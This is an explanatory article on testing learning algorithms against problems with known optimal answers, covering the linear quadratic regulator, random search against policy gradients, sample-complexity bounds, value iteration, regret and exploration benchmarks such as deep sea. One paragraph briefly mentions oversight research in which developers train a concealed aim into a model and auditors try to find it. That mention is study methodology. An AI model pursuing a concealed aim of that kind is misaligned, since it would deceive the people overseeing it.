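# Testing learning and oversight algorithms on problems with known answers

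## What a known-answer test is and what it can show

A known-answer test applies a method to a problem whose correct answer the experimenter already knows from a source other than the method. Machine learning researchers use these tests on algorithms that learn to act, tools that look for structure inside neural networks, and procedures people use to supervise AI systems. The test problem is usually much simpler than the one researchers want to solve, but it lets them measure how far a result is from the correct answer.

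Most benchmarks do not allow that measurement. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward, one standard task asks for a controller that makes a simulated human figure walk. Earlier papers had judged methods by how soon they reached a score of 2,500 or 5,280. Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, pointed out that the simulator gives 5 points for every time step on which the figure has not fallen over, so a figure that stands still for 1,000 steps collects almost 5,000. Their own method makes random changes to the numbers in a linear controller and adjusts them in the directions that increase the reward. It reached about 11,600, more than any result they had found in the literature. Even that score is hard to interpret, because nobody knew the best achievable score, and Mania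 and colleagues warned that the state of the art might be far below it.

Without knowing the best possible score, researchers can only rank methods. Ibrahim, Ouerdane and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning via Stochastic Converse Optimality*, call such evaluation "necessarily relative". Researchers can't tell from a ranking whether the winner is nearly perfect or every method is poor. A ranking also depends on how well the researchers ran the weaker methods. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu questioned several reported gains from reinforcement learning in language models, arguing that the papers had evaluated the original models badly.

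### Basic terms, with a small example

Suppose a cart is at position $s$ on a track, with a target at zero. At each step, a controller applies a push $a$, which moves the cart to $s + a$. Each step adds a penalty of $s^2/2 + a^2$, which grows with the cart's distance from the target and the size of the push. The goal is to minimize the total penalty over an unlimited number of steps.

A policy is a rule that maps each situation to an action. One policy moves straight to the target ($a = -s$) and incurs a total penalty of $1.5\,s^2$ from a starting position $s$. A cautious policy covers a quarter of the remaining distance at each step ($a = -s/4$) and incurs about $1.29\,s^2$. A benchmark that compared only these two would rank the cautious policy first. But the best policy covers half the remaining distance at each step and incurs exactly $s^2$, so the cautious policy's penalty is about 29%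 above the minimum.

The optimum is the best achievable value, here $s^2$, or the solution that reaches it. Reward is the number a learner tries to maximize, and a cost is a reward with its sign reversed. Regret is how much less reward the learner gets than it would by acting optimally, which is $0.29\,s^2$ for the cautious policy. Ground truth is the more general term for the correct answer against which an experimenter scores a method's output, whether that answer is a policy, a hidden pattern or a fact.

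A learning algorithm is a procedure that turns data or experience into a policy or a prediction. In the cart problem, it would receive only the positions, pushes and costs from its trials, not the formulas. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) distinguish the algorithm from the agent, which is the individual learner that one run of the algorithm produces. Agents from the same algorithm differ because they start from different random numbers and have different experiences, so one agent's good performance is only weak evidence that the algorithm is good.

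### How the answer can be known

The cart's optimum comes from an equation. If the total cost from position $s$ really is $s^2$, then the best push must minimise the cost of the present step plus the total cost from the next position:

$$\frac{s^2}{2} + a^2 + (s+a)^2 .$$

The minimum is $s^2$, at $a = -s/2$, which agrees with the assumption. The equation solved here is Bellman's equation, the standard condition for an optimal policy. The cart is a one-dimensional case of the linear quadratic regulator, a family of control problems with exact solutions. A designer can also work in reverse, choosing the optimal cost first and then deriving laws of motion that make it optimal. This technique is called converse optimality. Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, use it to build families of simulated arms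 and vehicles. They hide the optimum from the learning algorithms and use it only for scoring. Anyone can check the optimum by substituting it into Bellman's equation.

Where no formula exists, a computer can sometimes find the answer by exhaustive calculation. If a decision problem has few enough states and actions to list in a table, the computer can start from the last step and work back, recording the best action in each state. The result is as reliable as an answer derived from a formula, but the table soon becomes too large as the problem grows.

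Other methods look for patterns in data, and an experimenter can test them by planting a pattern for them to find. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew 3,200 random directions, mixed about twenty of them into each artificial data point, and checked how many directions a method could recover. The experimenter knows the planted pattern exactly, but the data may not contain enough information to distinguish it from other patterns. A researcher can also set a neural network's weights so that it carries out a chosen procedure, which a tool for explaining networks should then be able to find.

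No equation defines human preferences and judgements, so researchers who study them use substitutes. One is a stand-in judge, a fixed program that plays the part of the person. The experiment treats its scores as the truth, though a real person might disagree with them. Researchers can also withhold the answer key to a set of questions from a judge and test whether advice or debate from a more capable system leads the judge to the right answers. In a third approach, developers train a behaviour into a model, such as a concealed aim, and ask auditors who have not been told about it to find it. The developers know what they trained for, but this may differ from what the model learned.

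### Code, algorithm and score

The object of a known-answer test may be a piece of code, an algorithm, or the score that researchers use to rank algorithms.

The simplest use of a known-answer test is to find errors in code. A program that answers $a = +s/2$ on the cart problem probably contains a sign error, and an experimenter will find it far sooner there than in a simulated humanoid. Patterson and colleagues advise starting with an environment so simple that the experimenter is confident of the outcome. The expected outcome can be a failure. On Baird's counterexample, a problem with seven states, a common learning rule called temporal-difference learning produces estimates that diverge, or grow without limit, when the data come from a different policy than the one under study. If a program's estimates converge under these conditions, it is not running the plain version of the rule.

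Once the code is right, any remaining shortfall comes from the algorithm or its settings. A known optimum lets us measure that shortfall on the same scale across problems. Ouerdane and colleagues describe an experiment with 160 generated control problems and two versions of one learning algorithm that differed only in the optimiser, the routine that adjusts the network's weights. Each version trained on 80 problems. The experimenters divided the cost of every learned policy by the lowest possible cost, and found that the variance of this ratio differed between the versions by a factor of about 2.6. They could not have compared the versions using raw costs, because a cost of 50 may be excellent on one problem and poor on another.

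When researchers have to invent a score, they need to test it too. Sparse autoencoders are networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions, which are meant to be the model's features. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so the field ranks autoencoders by indirect scores. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data with 16,384 known features and checked whether the indirect scores rose with true quality. One score fell at some settings as true quality rose, and Chanin observes that a score can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing.

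These three targets are easy to confuse because a bad result may come from any of them. Putting the correct answer through the same procedure helps to separate them. Chanin included an autoencoder made from the true features, along with others whose weights were random or shuffled. If the autoencoder made from the true features scores badly, or one with random or shuffled weights scores well, the scoring is at fault.

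### The Linearization Principle

The best-known argument for testing a walking robot's control algorithm on a simple problem, such as a cart on a track, comes from Benjamin Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *The Linearization Principle*, he argues that an algorithm that behaves wildly on linear models will also behave wildly on complex nonlinear ones. He considers success on linear models necessary for a broadly useful method, but not sufficient.

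He explains the logic with a comparison from computer science. The 3SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of conditions, each of which joins three simple statements with "or". No fast general method is known. In 2SAT each condition joins only two statements, and fast methods have existed for decades. Solving 2SAT quickly therefore doesn't show that a method can solve 3SAT quickly. But any 2SAT problem can be turned into a 3SAT problem by repeating a statement in each condition, so a 3SAT solver that takes exponential time on 2SAT is not a fast general method for 3SAT.

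Simple cases also make it possible to trace a fault to its cause. Recht and four co-authors had found that Adam, a very popular optimiser, often gave worse results on new data than plain gradient descent, but they could learn little about why from the usual benchmarks. They therefore studied linear models with more parameters than data points, for which they could calculate exactly which solution Adam would reach. They constructed data on which gradient descent generalised perfectly for these models, while Adam's predictions were no better than random guesses.

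The principle is less certain than the comparison with SAT that supports it. Whether 2SAT is a special case of 3SAT is a matter of definition, but it is an empirical claim that an algorithm's trouble with linear problems will recur on the nonlinear problems its users care about. That claim is most persuasive when the algorithm's advocates present the algorithm as general-purpose. The Adam example shows that the optimiser can fail badly on data built to make it fail, but not how often ordinary data have that form. Recht himself used Adam in the experiments of his 2018 survey, *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, where he also states the principle more mildly, writing that it "tends to be the case" that failure on a simple problem indicates a flaw in the method.

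The link has some independent support. A short essay, *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model*, starts from suspicion of such comparisons but concedes that linear regression has a good record of reproducing broad patterns in how neural networks learn. One of these is double descent, in which error on new data falls, rises and falls again as a model grows. Still, "tends to" is a claim about how often something happens, so it needs probabilities.

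### How far a result should move belief

Call a method sound if it would work on the problem of interest, and suppose that a fraction $h$ of sound methods and a fraction $u$ of unsound ones pass a given test. If $p$ is the probability of soundness before the test, Bayes' rule gives the probability after a pass:

$$P(\text{sound} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,u}.$$

For a failure, $1-h$ and $1-u$ replace $h$ and $u$. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of sound methods pass, 60% of unsound ones pass, and the prior probability of soundness is 50%. Out of 200 methods, half of them sound, 90 sound and 60 unsound ones pass, so a pass raises the probability of soundness from 50% to 60%. The other 10 sound and 40 unsound methods fail, so a failure lowers it to 20%.

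The test is informative only because the pass rates for sound methods ($h$) and unsound methods ($u$) differ. If both were 90%, neither a pass nor a failure would change the probability that a method is sound. A pass is 1.5 times as likely from a sound method as from an unsound one, while a failure is four times as likely from an unsound method. These ratios determine how much each result changes the probability. Recht's principle, read strictly, sets $h$ at 100%. A failure is then conclusive, but with $u$ still at 60%, a pass raises the probability only to 62.5%. For a pass to count for more, the test must be one that unsound methods rarely pass. With $h$ at 90% and $u$ at 10%, a pass raises the probability to 90%.

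Sound methods sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the problem of interest, such as a bug or a badly chosen setting, and unsound methods often pass because their designers have adjusted them to the test. In *Updates on Policy Gradients*, Recht (2018) worried that each parameter added to a struggling algorithm made it easier to overfit the simple example. Mania and colleagues give an extreme case in which a researcher fixes the random numbers in advance on an easy minimisation problem and tries many step sizes until one lands next to the minimum in a single step. By reporting only that run, the researcher could claim that the algorithm needs one sample, although the search for the step size used a great many and the setting would be useless on the next problem. Experimenters can avoid this by tuning on some problems and testing on others, which is easy when they can generate new problems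 along with their answers.

Passes on several tests count as separate evidence only if the tests are independent. With the figures above, two independent passes would bring the probability to 69%, but if the second test has the same loophole as the first, its pass adds nothing. Varying the test problems helps, and it often changes how the methods rank. In experiments by Ouerdane and colleagues, the algorithm TD3 came closest to the optimum on a simulated arm that started each trial in a random position. When the arm always started from the same position, another algorithm, PPO, came closest by a wide margin. Anyone who judges a method sound therefore has to say which class of problems the judgement covers, and both pass rates may change for a different class.

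## Control problems with an exact solution

The cart on its track had one position, one push and no disturbances. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) extends that problem to any number of state variables and actions, usually with random noise, and still has an exact solution.

### The Riccati equation

Let the state $s_t$ be a list of $n$ numbers, such as the temperatures of $n$ machines, and the action $a_t$ a list of $m$ numbers. The state changes, and costs accrue, according to

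$$s_{t+1} = A s_t + B a_t + w_t, \qquad c_t = s_t^\top Q s_t + a_t^\top R a_t .$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the state develops without intervention, and $B$ describes the effect of the actions. The matrices $Q$ and $R$ set the penalties for deviating from zero and for acting. The noise $w_t$ has mean zero and covariance $W$. The cart example had $A = B = 1$, $Q = 1/2$, $R = 1$ and no noise. Noise keeps pushing the state away from zero, so the total cost over an unlimited number of steps is infinite, and the goal becomes to minimize the average cost per step.

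To find it, suppose that starting from state $s$ instead of from zero adds $s^\top P s$ to future costs, where $P$ is an unknown matrix, and call the lowest average cost $\lambda$. Bellman's equation then reads

$$\lambda + s^\top P s = \min_a \left\{ s^\top Q s + a^\top R a + \mathbb{E}\left[(As+Ba+w)^\top P\,(As+Ba+w)\right] \right\}.$$

The noise has mean zero and does not depend on the action, so it only adds a constant, $\mathrm{tr}(PW)$, the sum of the diagonal entries of $PW$. Setting the derivative with respect to $a$ to zero gives

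$$a = -Ks, \qquad K = (R + B^\top P B)^{-1} B^\top P A .$$

Putting this action back into Bellman's equation and matching the terms that contain $s$ gives the Riccati equation, in which $K$ stands for the formula above and so depends on $P$ too:

$$P = Q + A^\top P\,(A - BK) .$$

The remaining terms give $\lambda = \mathrm{tr}(PW)$. The best policy is linear and multiplies the state by a fixed matrix $K$, the gain. More noise raises the lowest achievable cost but doesn't change the best policy, because $W$ does not appear in the formula for $K$.

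With one state, one action and every constant equal to 1, the Riccati equation becomes $p = 1 + p - p^2/(1+p)$, which simplifies to $p^2 = 1 + p$. Its positive solution is $p = 1.618$. The best gain is $p/(1+p) = 0.618$, and the lowest average cost is 1.618 per step. A computer can reach the same answer by starting from $p = 0$ and repeatedly applying the right-hand side of the first equation, which gives 1, 1.5, 1.6, 1.615 and 1.618.

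We can also work out the cost of any other gain $k$. The state follows $s_{t+1} = (1-k)s_t + w_t$, so its long-run variance $v$ satisfies $v = (1-k)^2 v + 1$, and the average cost is

$$(1+k^2)\,v = \frac{1+k^2}{2k-k^2} \qquad \text{for } 0 < k < 2 .$$

| Gain | Average cost | Excess over the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.316 | 229% |
| 0.5 | 1.667 | 3% |
| 0.618 | 1.618 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 24% |
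| 1.9 | 24.26 | 1,400% |
| 2 or more | infinite | infinite |

*On the Global Convergence of Actor-Critic* (Yang, Chen et al., 2019) gives the matrix version of this formula, which can be used to score any linear policy without simulating it. The cost is nearly flat around the best gain and rises steeply towards the edge of the stable range, beyond which the state grows without limit. Learning algorithms that try gains at random can therefore incur enormous costs, and much of the research on LQR concerns how to avoid them.

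### Random search on an unstable system

In 2018, researchers commonly compared learning algorithms for continuous control on walking tasks in a physics simulator called MuJoCo, although nobody knew the best achievable scores. Mania and colleagues also objected that results varied so much between runs that it was hard to tell good policies from bad ones, and that new tasks were hard to create, so the field might be fitting its methods to a few old ones. They trained their own random search method from 100 random seeds, while earlier papers had typically used fewer than ten. It succeeded in about 70% of runs on most of the tasks but in only 20% on one. Some of the simulated humanoids hopped on one leg or walked backwards. In a blog post on the same work, Recht added that walking is difficult because of the contact between foot and ground, which MuJoCo smooths, so a gait that scores well might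 not work on a real robot.

Mania and colleagues proposed LQR with hidden $A$ and $B$ as a simpler benchmark. Anyone can generate new systems and compute the best cost for each. They chose a small but difficult system from *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Dean, Mania and colleagues, 2017). It has three states in a row, each with its own action. At every step, each state grows by 1%, gains 1% of the value of each neighbouring state, and changes by the amount of its action, plus noise. So $A$ has 1.01 along the diagonal, 0.01 next to it and zeros elsewhere, and $B$ is the identity matrix. The cost weights each squared action by 1 and each squared state by only 0.001.

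In his survey, Recht interprets the three states as the temperatures of three heat sources in a data centre, each with its own cooler. Without cooling, deviations grow by up to 2.4% per step, a rate that doubles them in about 29 steps. With noise of variance 1, solving the Riccati equation gives a minimum average cost of about 0.137.

The problem is difficult because the growth is slow and cooling is heavily penalized. For a single heat source with a growth factor of 1.01 and the same penalties, the best gain is 0.042, and a gain slightly above 0.01 is enough to stop the growth. A learner that wrongly estimates the factor at 0.95 predicts that the temperature will settle without cooling. The Riccati equation then gives a gain of 0.009, and the temperature keeps rising.

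Mania and colleagues compared three methods. Their own random search adjusts the nine numbers in $K$. Least-squares policy iteration (LSPI) estimates the future cost of each action under the current policy, switches to the actions with the lowest estimated costs, and repeats. Nominal control estimates $A$ and $B$ by linear regression and solves the Riccati equation as if the estimates were exact. Researchers call nominal control model-based because it estimates the laws of motion, and they call the other two methods model-free.

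Over 100 trials, they recorded how often each method found a stabilising controller, meaning one that keeps the state from growing without limit, and how its cost compared with the optimum. Nominal control needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than either other method. Random search eventually found nearly optimal controllers, but it took far more samples than LSPI to find a stabilising one. However, LSPI must be given an initial controller that already stabilises a version of the problem in which later costs count for less, while random search needs no special starting point.

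The system also exposed a weakness in random search that had not appeared in the walking tasks. To make the humanoid walk, Mania and colleagues had to normalise each state variable using its running mean and spread. They found this version of random search impractical for LQR because the states grow exponentially whenever the policy fails to stabilise the system.

Recht later repeated the comparison with all costs multiplied by 1,000, which leaves the best policy unchanged. This time LSPI did worse than random search. He suspected that this was because LSPI needs a stabilising controller in every round and careful tuning of the discount on later costs. Which of the two model-free methods does better thus seems to depend on details of the set-up, but the model-based methods were well ahead in both experiments.

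However, nominal control often produced controllers that failed to stabilise the system in Recht's experiments. Dean and colleagues had designed a method for this problem called Coarse-ID control. It estimates how wrong the model might be and chooses a controller that works for every system within that margin. In their experiments, it found stabilising controllers where methods that ignored the model's errors did not.

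### A conjecture about policy gradients

The comparison by Mania and colleagues left out policy-gradient methods, which are among the most widely used in reinforcement learning. These methods add random noise to each action and adjust the policy to favour the actions that led to lower costs. The paper offers only a conjecture that they would struggle on the three-state system. Because the states diverge slowly, a learner needs long trials to tell a good controller from a bad one, and the randomness of policy-gradient estimates grows with trial length.

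Later experiments came close to testing this. *Model-Free Linear Quadratic Control via Reduction to Expert Prediction* (2018) used the same system to compare a new method, MFLQ, with LSPI and model-based control. *Finite-time Analysis of Approximate Policy Iteration for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2019) included policy gradients, but on a system that is stable without control, so the learner could start from a gain of zero. On the three-state system, it compared only LSPI, MFLQ and nominal control, and nominal control again did significantly better than the others.

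Recht tried policy gradients on an easier problem, in which a force moves an object along a line. Nominal control estimated the laws of motion to three digits from a single trial of ten steps, and both it and LSPI were indistinguishable from the optimum. Policy gradient needed thousands of times as many samples as nominal control, and Recht could get it to converge only with the Adam optimiser and a standard trick for reducing randomness. This suggests that policy gradients are inefficient on LQR in general. The result is weak evidence about the conjectured cause, because the trials were short and deviations in that system do not grow exponentially.

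The cause is more complicated than the conjecture implies. *Analyzing the Variance of Policy Gradient Estimators for the Linear-Quadratic Regulator* (Preiss, Arnold and colleagues, 2019) studied REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method. For a single state and a stable policy that is already optimal, its lower bound implies that the variance of the estimated gradient grows at least as fast as the cube of the number of steps. But variance predicted learning speed poorly. In the paper's simulations, adding more noise to the actions made REINFORCE learn faster, even where it increased the variance. No one seems to have tested the conjecture directly, although doing so would take little computing power.

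### What theory adds

When policy gradient does badly in an experiment, it may be slow, or it may be stuck at a policy that no small change can improve. Getting stuck was a serious concern because, with several states, the cost is not a convex function of the gain, so it need not have a bowl shape with a single lowest point. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (Fazel, Ge and colleagues, 2018) proved that the method still converges to the optimum, and that the number of samples it needs grows only polynomially with the relevant quantities.

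The proof works because the slope can be small only where the cost is close to its minimum. If $f(K)$ is the cost of a stabilising policy and $f^*$ the lowest cost, then for some constant $\mu > 0$

$$\mu\,\big(f(K) - f^*\big) \le \lVert \nabla f(K) \rVert^2 .$$

In the scalar example, the derivative of the cost is zero only where $k^2 + k - 1 = 0$, and the only solution in the stable range is 0.618. Yang and colleagues proved a similar result for actor-critic methods, which replace the observed future costs in a policy gradient with learned estimates.

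Later work has reduced the number of samples needed to get within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest cost. Li and Xie (2026), in *(Cheap) Stochastic Policy Gradient Converges with High Probability for Linear Quadratic Regulator*, trace the bounds for gradient methods from $1/\varepsilon^5$ through $1/\varepsilon^2$ and $1/\varepsilon^{3/2}$ to $1/\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors. At $1/\varepsilon$, halving the error takes about twice as many samples. Some of the fastest earlier methods collected a lot of data before each update to make each step close to an exact gradient step. Others used little data per update, but their guarantees held only on average and assumed that the policy never became unstable. Li and Xie proved that, with high probability, policy gradient can reach the $1/\varepsilon$ rate with only a few interactions per update and remain stable throughout. Raising that probability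 closer to 1 takes few extra samples.

Random search can need even fewer cost evaluations in a noise-free simulator. Mohammadi, Soltanolkotabi and Jovanović (2020), in *Learning the model-free linear quadratic regulator via random search*, proved that the number of evaluations needs to grow only as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for continuous-time systems. Their method starts two simulations from the same state, with opposite changes to the gain, and compares the costs. The resulting gradient estimate can be quite inaccurate, but its direction is good enough for each update to reduce the error by a constant factor.

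These rates look less impressive when compared with model-based control. Li and Xie note that when the motion is noise-free, a fixed number of interactions is enough to determine $A$ and $B$ exactly. The three-state system has 18 unknown entries, and each step supplies three equations, so six well-chosen steps are enough. With noise, a fixed number of steps no longer determines the matrices exactly, and work on this case is more recent. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Model-free Policy Gradient Methods for LQR with Stochastic Data* (2025) points out that several earlier analyses of methods that learn a policy directly from data covered only noise-free motion. *Sample-Efficient Model-Free Policy Gradient Methods for Stochastic LQR via Robust Linear Regression* (2025) extends two faster variants of policy gradient to noisy data.

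Most of the guarantees also assume that the learner starts with a stabilising policy. *Towards a Theoretical Foundation of Policy Optimization for Learning Control Policies* (2022) acknowledges that such a policy is hard to find for an unknown system. On the three-state system, finding one is a large part of the task. *Sample Complexity of Linear Quadratic Regulator Without Initial Stability* (2025) removes the assumption and gives a bound of about $1/\varepsilon^2$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error in the gain. Near the optimum, the excess cost is roughly proportional to the square of that error, so this bound is similar to a rate of $1/\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is the error in the cost.

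All these results are upper bounds on the number of samples a method needs, so they can't show that one method is worse than another. That requires lower bounds, which Tu and Recht (2018) proved for policy gradient in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. They considered a simple family of stable systems with $n$ states and $d$ actions, where actions add nothing to the cost and the best policy cancels the predictable part of the motion at every step. After $N$ trials of $T$ steps each, the excess cost of nominal control is at most of order $nd/N$, and no method that learns from such trials can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

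The excess cost of policy gradient depends on how it reduces randomness. With effectively no reduction, it is at least of order $T^2 d n^3/N$. Subtracting the expected future cost from the observed cost lowers this bound to $T d n^2/N$. If the learner also knows exactly how much better or worse each action is than the policy's average, the bound falls to $d^2 n/N$. Ignoring constants, these bounds are 1,000,000, 1,000 and 5 times the figure for nominal control when there are $n = 10$ states, $d = 5$ actions and $T = 100$ steps per trial.

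Tu and Recht confirm part of the reasoning behind the conjecture, since long trials make policy gradient much less efficient in two of the three cases. In the third, trial length makes no difference, but only because the analysis gives the learner information it would normally have to estimate. The bounds also hold only in the limit of many trials and for one schedule of step sizes.

The gap is partly due to how much information each method gets from a step. Recht observes that each transition gives a model-based learner one equation per state variable, but gives methods such as LSPI only one equation in total.

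### How dimension and horizon change the ranking

Mania and colleagues concluded that random search could match policy gradients, contrary to common belief. Vemula, Sun and Bagnell, in *Exploration in Action Space*, asked when this holds. Random search explores by changing the policy's parameters, so exploration gets harder as the number of parameters grows. Policy gradient explores by changing the actions, so exploration gets harder as the number of action variables multiplied by the number of steps (the horizon) grows. In their analysis, the method with the smaller of these two numbers has the advantage.

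They tested this on an LQR problem with 100 states and one action variable, so a linear policy has 100 parameters. They counted the samples each method needed to come within 5% of the optimal policy's performance, for horizons from 10 to 160 steps. REINFORCE consistently needed fewer samples than random search up to a horizon of about 40. The analysis correctly predicted that random search would take the lead at longer horizons, but this happened at 160 steps rather than the predicted 100, and by then REINFORCE's results varied greatly between seeds.

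The same comparison explains why random search did well at walking. One of the MuJoCo walkers has 17 state variables and 6 action variables, and its trials usually last 1,000 steps. A linear policy therefore has 102 parameters, while policy gradient has to explore 6,000 action values per trial. On the three-state system, a policy has nine parameters and each step has three action values, so by the same rule random search should do better on any trial longer than three steps. This indirectly supports the conjecture that policy gradients would do badly on that system.

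The advantage reverses when the network is large and the task is short. Vemula and colleagues turned handwritten digit recognition into a one-step problem, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. With a network of 21,840 parameters, REINFORCE learned much faster than random search. A benchmark of only small linear systems with long trials would have made random search look better.

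### What LQR leaves out

LQR is unusually favourable for learning. A linear policy is optimal even among nonlinear policies that remember the whole past, so the test can't show whether a method can find a complicated policy. The learner also sees the full state. Controlling a robot that has to infer its position from camera images is much harder, and success on LQR is no evidence that a method can do it.

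The comparison between model-based and model-free methods has a similar weakness. Nominal control fits a linear model, and in LQR the true system is linear, so with enough data the model becomes exactly right. Tu and Recht mention a common rule of thumb that model-free methods need more data but end up with better policies, because they are not affected by errors in a wrong model. LQR can test whether model-free methods need more data, but not whether avoiding a wrong model gives them better policies.

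Small additions to a control problem can remove its exact solution. Schiffer and Janson (2024), in *Foundations of Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, require the state to stay within a safe range, as when a heating system must keep a room between two temperatures. The optimal policy then has no closed-form solution, even when the laws of motion are known. Earlier studies measured regret against the best safe linear policy, but Schiffer and Janson point out that this policy can be far worse than the best safe policy, so an algorithm could have almost no regret by the older measure and still perform badly.

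Exploration is easy in LQR too. In Recht's example, ten random pushes were enough to learn nearly everything about the system, and the learner gets useful feedback from the cost at every step. Many harder problems give no reward until the learner has made a long series of correct choices, which random actions will almost never produce. To test this harder kind of exploration against a known optimum, researchers use problems with few enough states and actions to list in a table.

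## Small decision problems solved by exhaustive computation

Researchers call a decision problem that fits in a table a tabular Markov decision process (MDP). For every state $s$ and action $a$, the table contains the expected reward $r(s,a)$ and the probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of moving to each possible next state $s'$. Neither depends on how the learner reached $s$. A table can hold any rules of this kind, not only the linear motion and quadratic costs of LQR. A computer can still find the best policy exactly by using the table, which the learner doesn't see.

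### Value iteration

Let $V^*(s)$ be the most reward that any policy can expect to collect from state $s$ onwards. In a problem with no fixed end, a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 keeps the total finite: a reward counts for $\gamma$ times as much if it comes one step later. Bellman's equation then reads

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \left\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, V^*(s') \right\}.$$

Value iteration solves this by repeated substitution. It starts with a guess for every state, usually zero, puts the guesses into the right-hand side, and uses the results as the next guesses.

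Suppose a worn machine earns 1 a day. A repair takes a day, during which the machine earns nothing, and from then on it earns 4 a day. With $\gamma = 1/2$, the first five sweeps through the table give these values:

| Sweep | Worn, if run | Worn, if repaired today | Value when worn | Value after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7.5 |
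| 5 | 2.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 7.75 |

After one sweep, running the worn machine looks better, because the values cover only a single day. From the second sweep on, repairing it is better. The values approach 4 and 8, which satisfy the equation exactly.

The method always converges because each sweep multiplies the largest error by $\gamma$ or less. Let $e$ be the largest error in the current guesses. The sum in Bellman's equation is a weighted average of the guesses, so its error is at most $e$, and multiplying by $\gamma$ reduces this to at most $\gamma e$. Taking the maximum over actions can't increase the error, because if every number in a set is off by at most $\gamma e$, so is their maximum. For the machine, the largest error falls from 8 to 4, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing the error a hundredfold can take about 460 sweeps, which is still quick for a small table. If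 the problem ends after a fixed number of steps, no discount is needed, and working back from the last step gives the exact answer with one sweep per step.

### Measuring regret

An owner who never repairs the worn machine collects $1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + \dots = 2$, while the optimum is 4, so this policy has a regret of 2. A learner changes its policy as it gains experience. Researchers therefore add up the regret over $K$ attempts, called episodes:

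$$R_K = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left( V^*(s_1) - V^{\pi_k}(s_1) \right),$$

where $s_1$ is the starting state and $V^{\pi_k}$ is the expected reward of the policy used in episode $k$. If the learner settles on a bad policy, $R_K$ grows in proportion to $K$. If $R_K$ grows more slowly than $K$, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero, and *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (2026) calls such an algorithm "no-regret". A curve of raw scores levels off in either case.

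Regret is especially easy to calculate in a multi-armed bandit, a decision problem with only one state. The learner repeatedly chooses one of several "arms", each of which pays out with a fixed but unknown probability. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a formula that multiplies each arm's number of pulls by its shortfall compared with the best arm, then adds up the results. If one arm pays 60% of the time and four others pay 40%, a learner that chooses at random will pull the worse arms about 80 times in 100, for a regret of $80 \times 0.2 = 16$. The number of payouts in 100 pulls varies by about 5 through luck alone, but calculating regret from the pulls avoids that noise.

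### Chains that defeat random exploration

Small tables let researchers build problems around a single difficulty. The standard test of exploration is a chain on which only one sequence of actions leads to the reward. *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019) describes a version called deep sea. The learner starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid and moves down one row at each step, going either left or right. Each move to the right carries a penalty of $0.01/N$. Moving right at every step earns a reward of 1, so the best possible total is 0.99 after penalties.

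A learner that picks directions at random moves right $N$ times in a row with probability $2^{-N}$. On average, it needs about a thousand episodes to do so for $N = 10$, a million for $N = 20$ and $10^{15}$ for $N = 50$. Many practical algorithms take the action that looks best and only occasionally act at random. They can do even worse, because they learn from the small penalties to go left. Once such a learner prefers left, acting at random 5% of the time makes it go right on only 2.5% of steps, and its chance of finding the reward on a ten-step chain is about one in $10^{16}$ per episode.

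Directed exploration is much faster. Suppose a learner remembers where each action led and assumes that any untried action will earn 1. Before every episode, it computes the best plan on this basis. If the plan includes an untried action, the learner will reach it and find out what it does. Otherwise, the plan's value is correct and at least as high as the true optimum, so the plan is optimal. The grid has $N(N+1)/2$ reachable positions with two actions each, so the learner needs at most $N(N+1)$ episodes before it acts optimally, or 2,550 for $N = 50$.

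To explore, posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL) maintains a probability distribution over possible tables and draws one at random before each episode. It solves that table exactly and follows the table's best policy until the episode ends. Researchers still use deep sea to compare such methods. *Delightful Exploration* (2026) reports a method that matches or beats PSRL at every size tested.

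Other chains add a small reward that can distract the learner from a larger one. In RiverSwim, swimming downstream gives a tiny reward immediately, while a much larger one lies upstream against a current that often holds the swimmer back. *DARLING* (2026) uses a "combination lock" in which a wrong action leads to a trap that yields at most 1/8 over the episode. Two paths avoid the trap, one ending in a reward of 1 and the other in 0.25. A learner can fail by never leaving the trap or by settling for the worse path.

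### bsuite

Osband and colleagues collected deep sea and other small experiments into a suite called bsuite. Some test memory, tolerance of noise, or credit assignment (working out which earlier action led to a later reward). Most come in a range of sizes, so researchers can see where an algorithm begins to fail. A few, such as balancing a pole on a cart, have continuous states, so they are not tabular.

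The main comparison covered three learning algorithms that use neural networks. DQN trains a network to estimate the future reward of each action, and explores by acting at random 5% of the time. Bootstrapped DQN trains several such networks to estimate its own uncertainty, and uses that estimate to direct exploration. The third algorithm is an actor-critic method with a recurrent network, which can carry information from one step to the next.

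The two versions of DQN performed almost identically except on exploration. Only Bootstrapped DQN did well on deep sea, and its learning time grew steadily with grid size up to the largest grid, $N = 50$. It needed about ten networks to solve the large grids reliably, and thirty were not much better.

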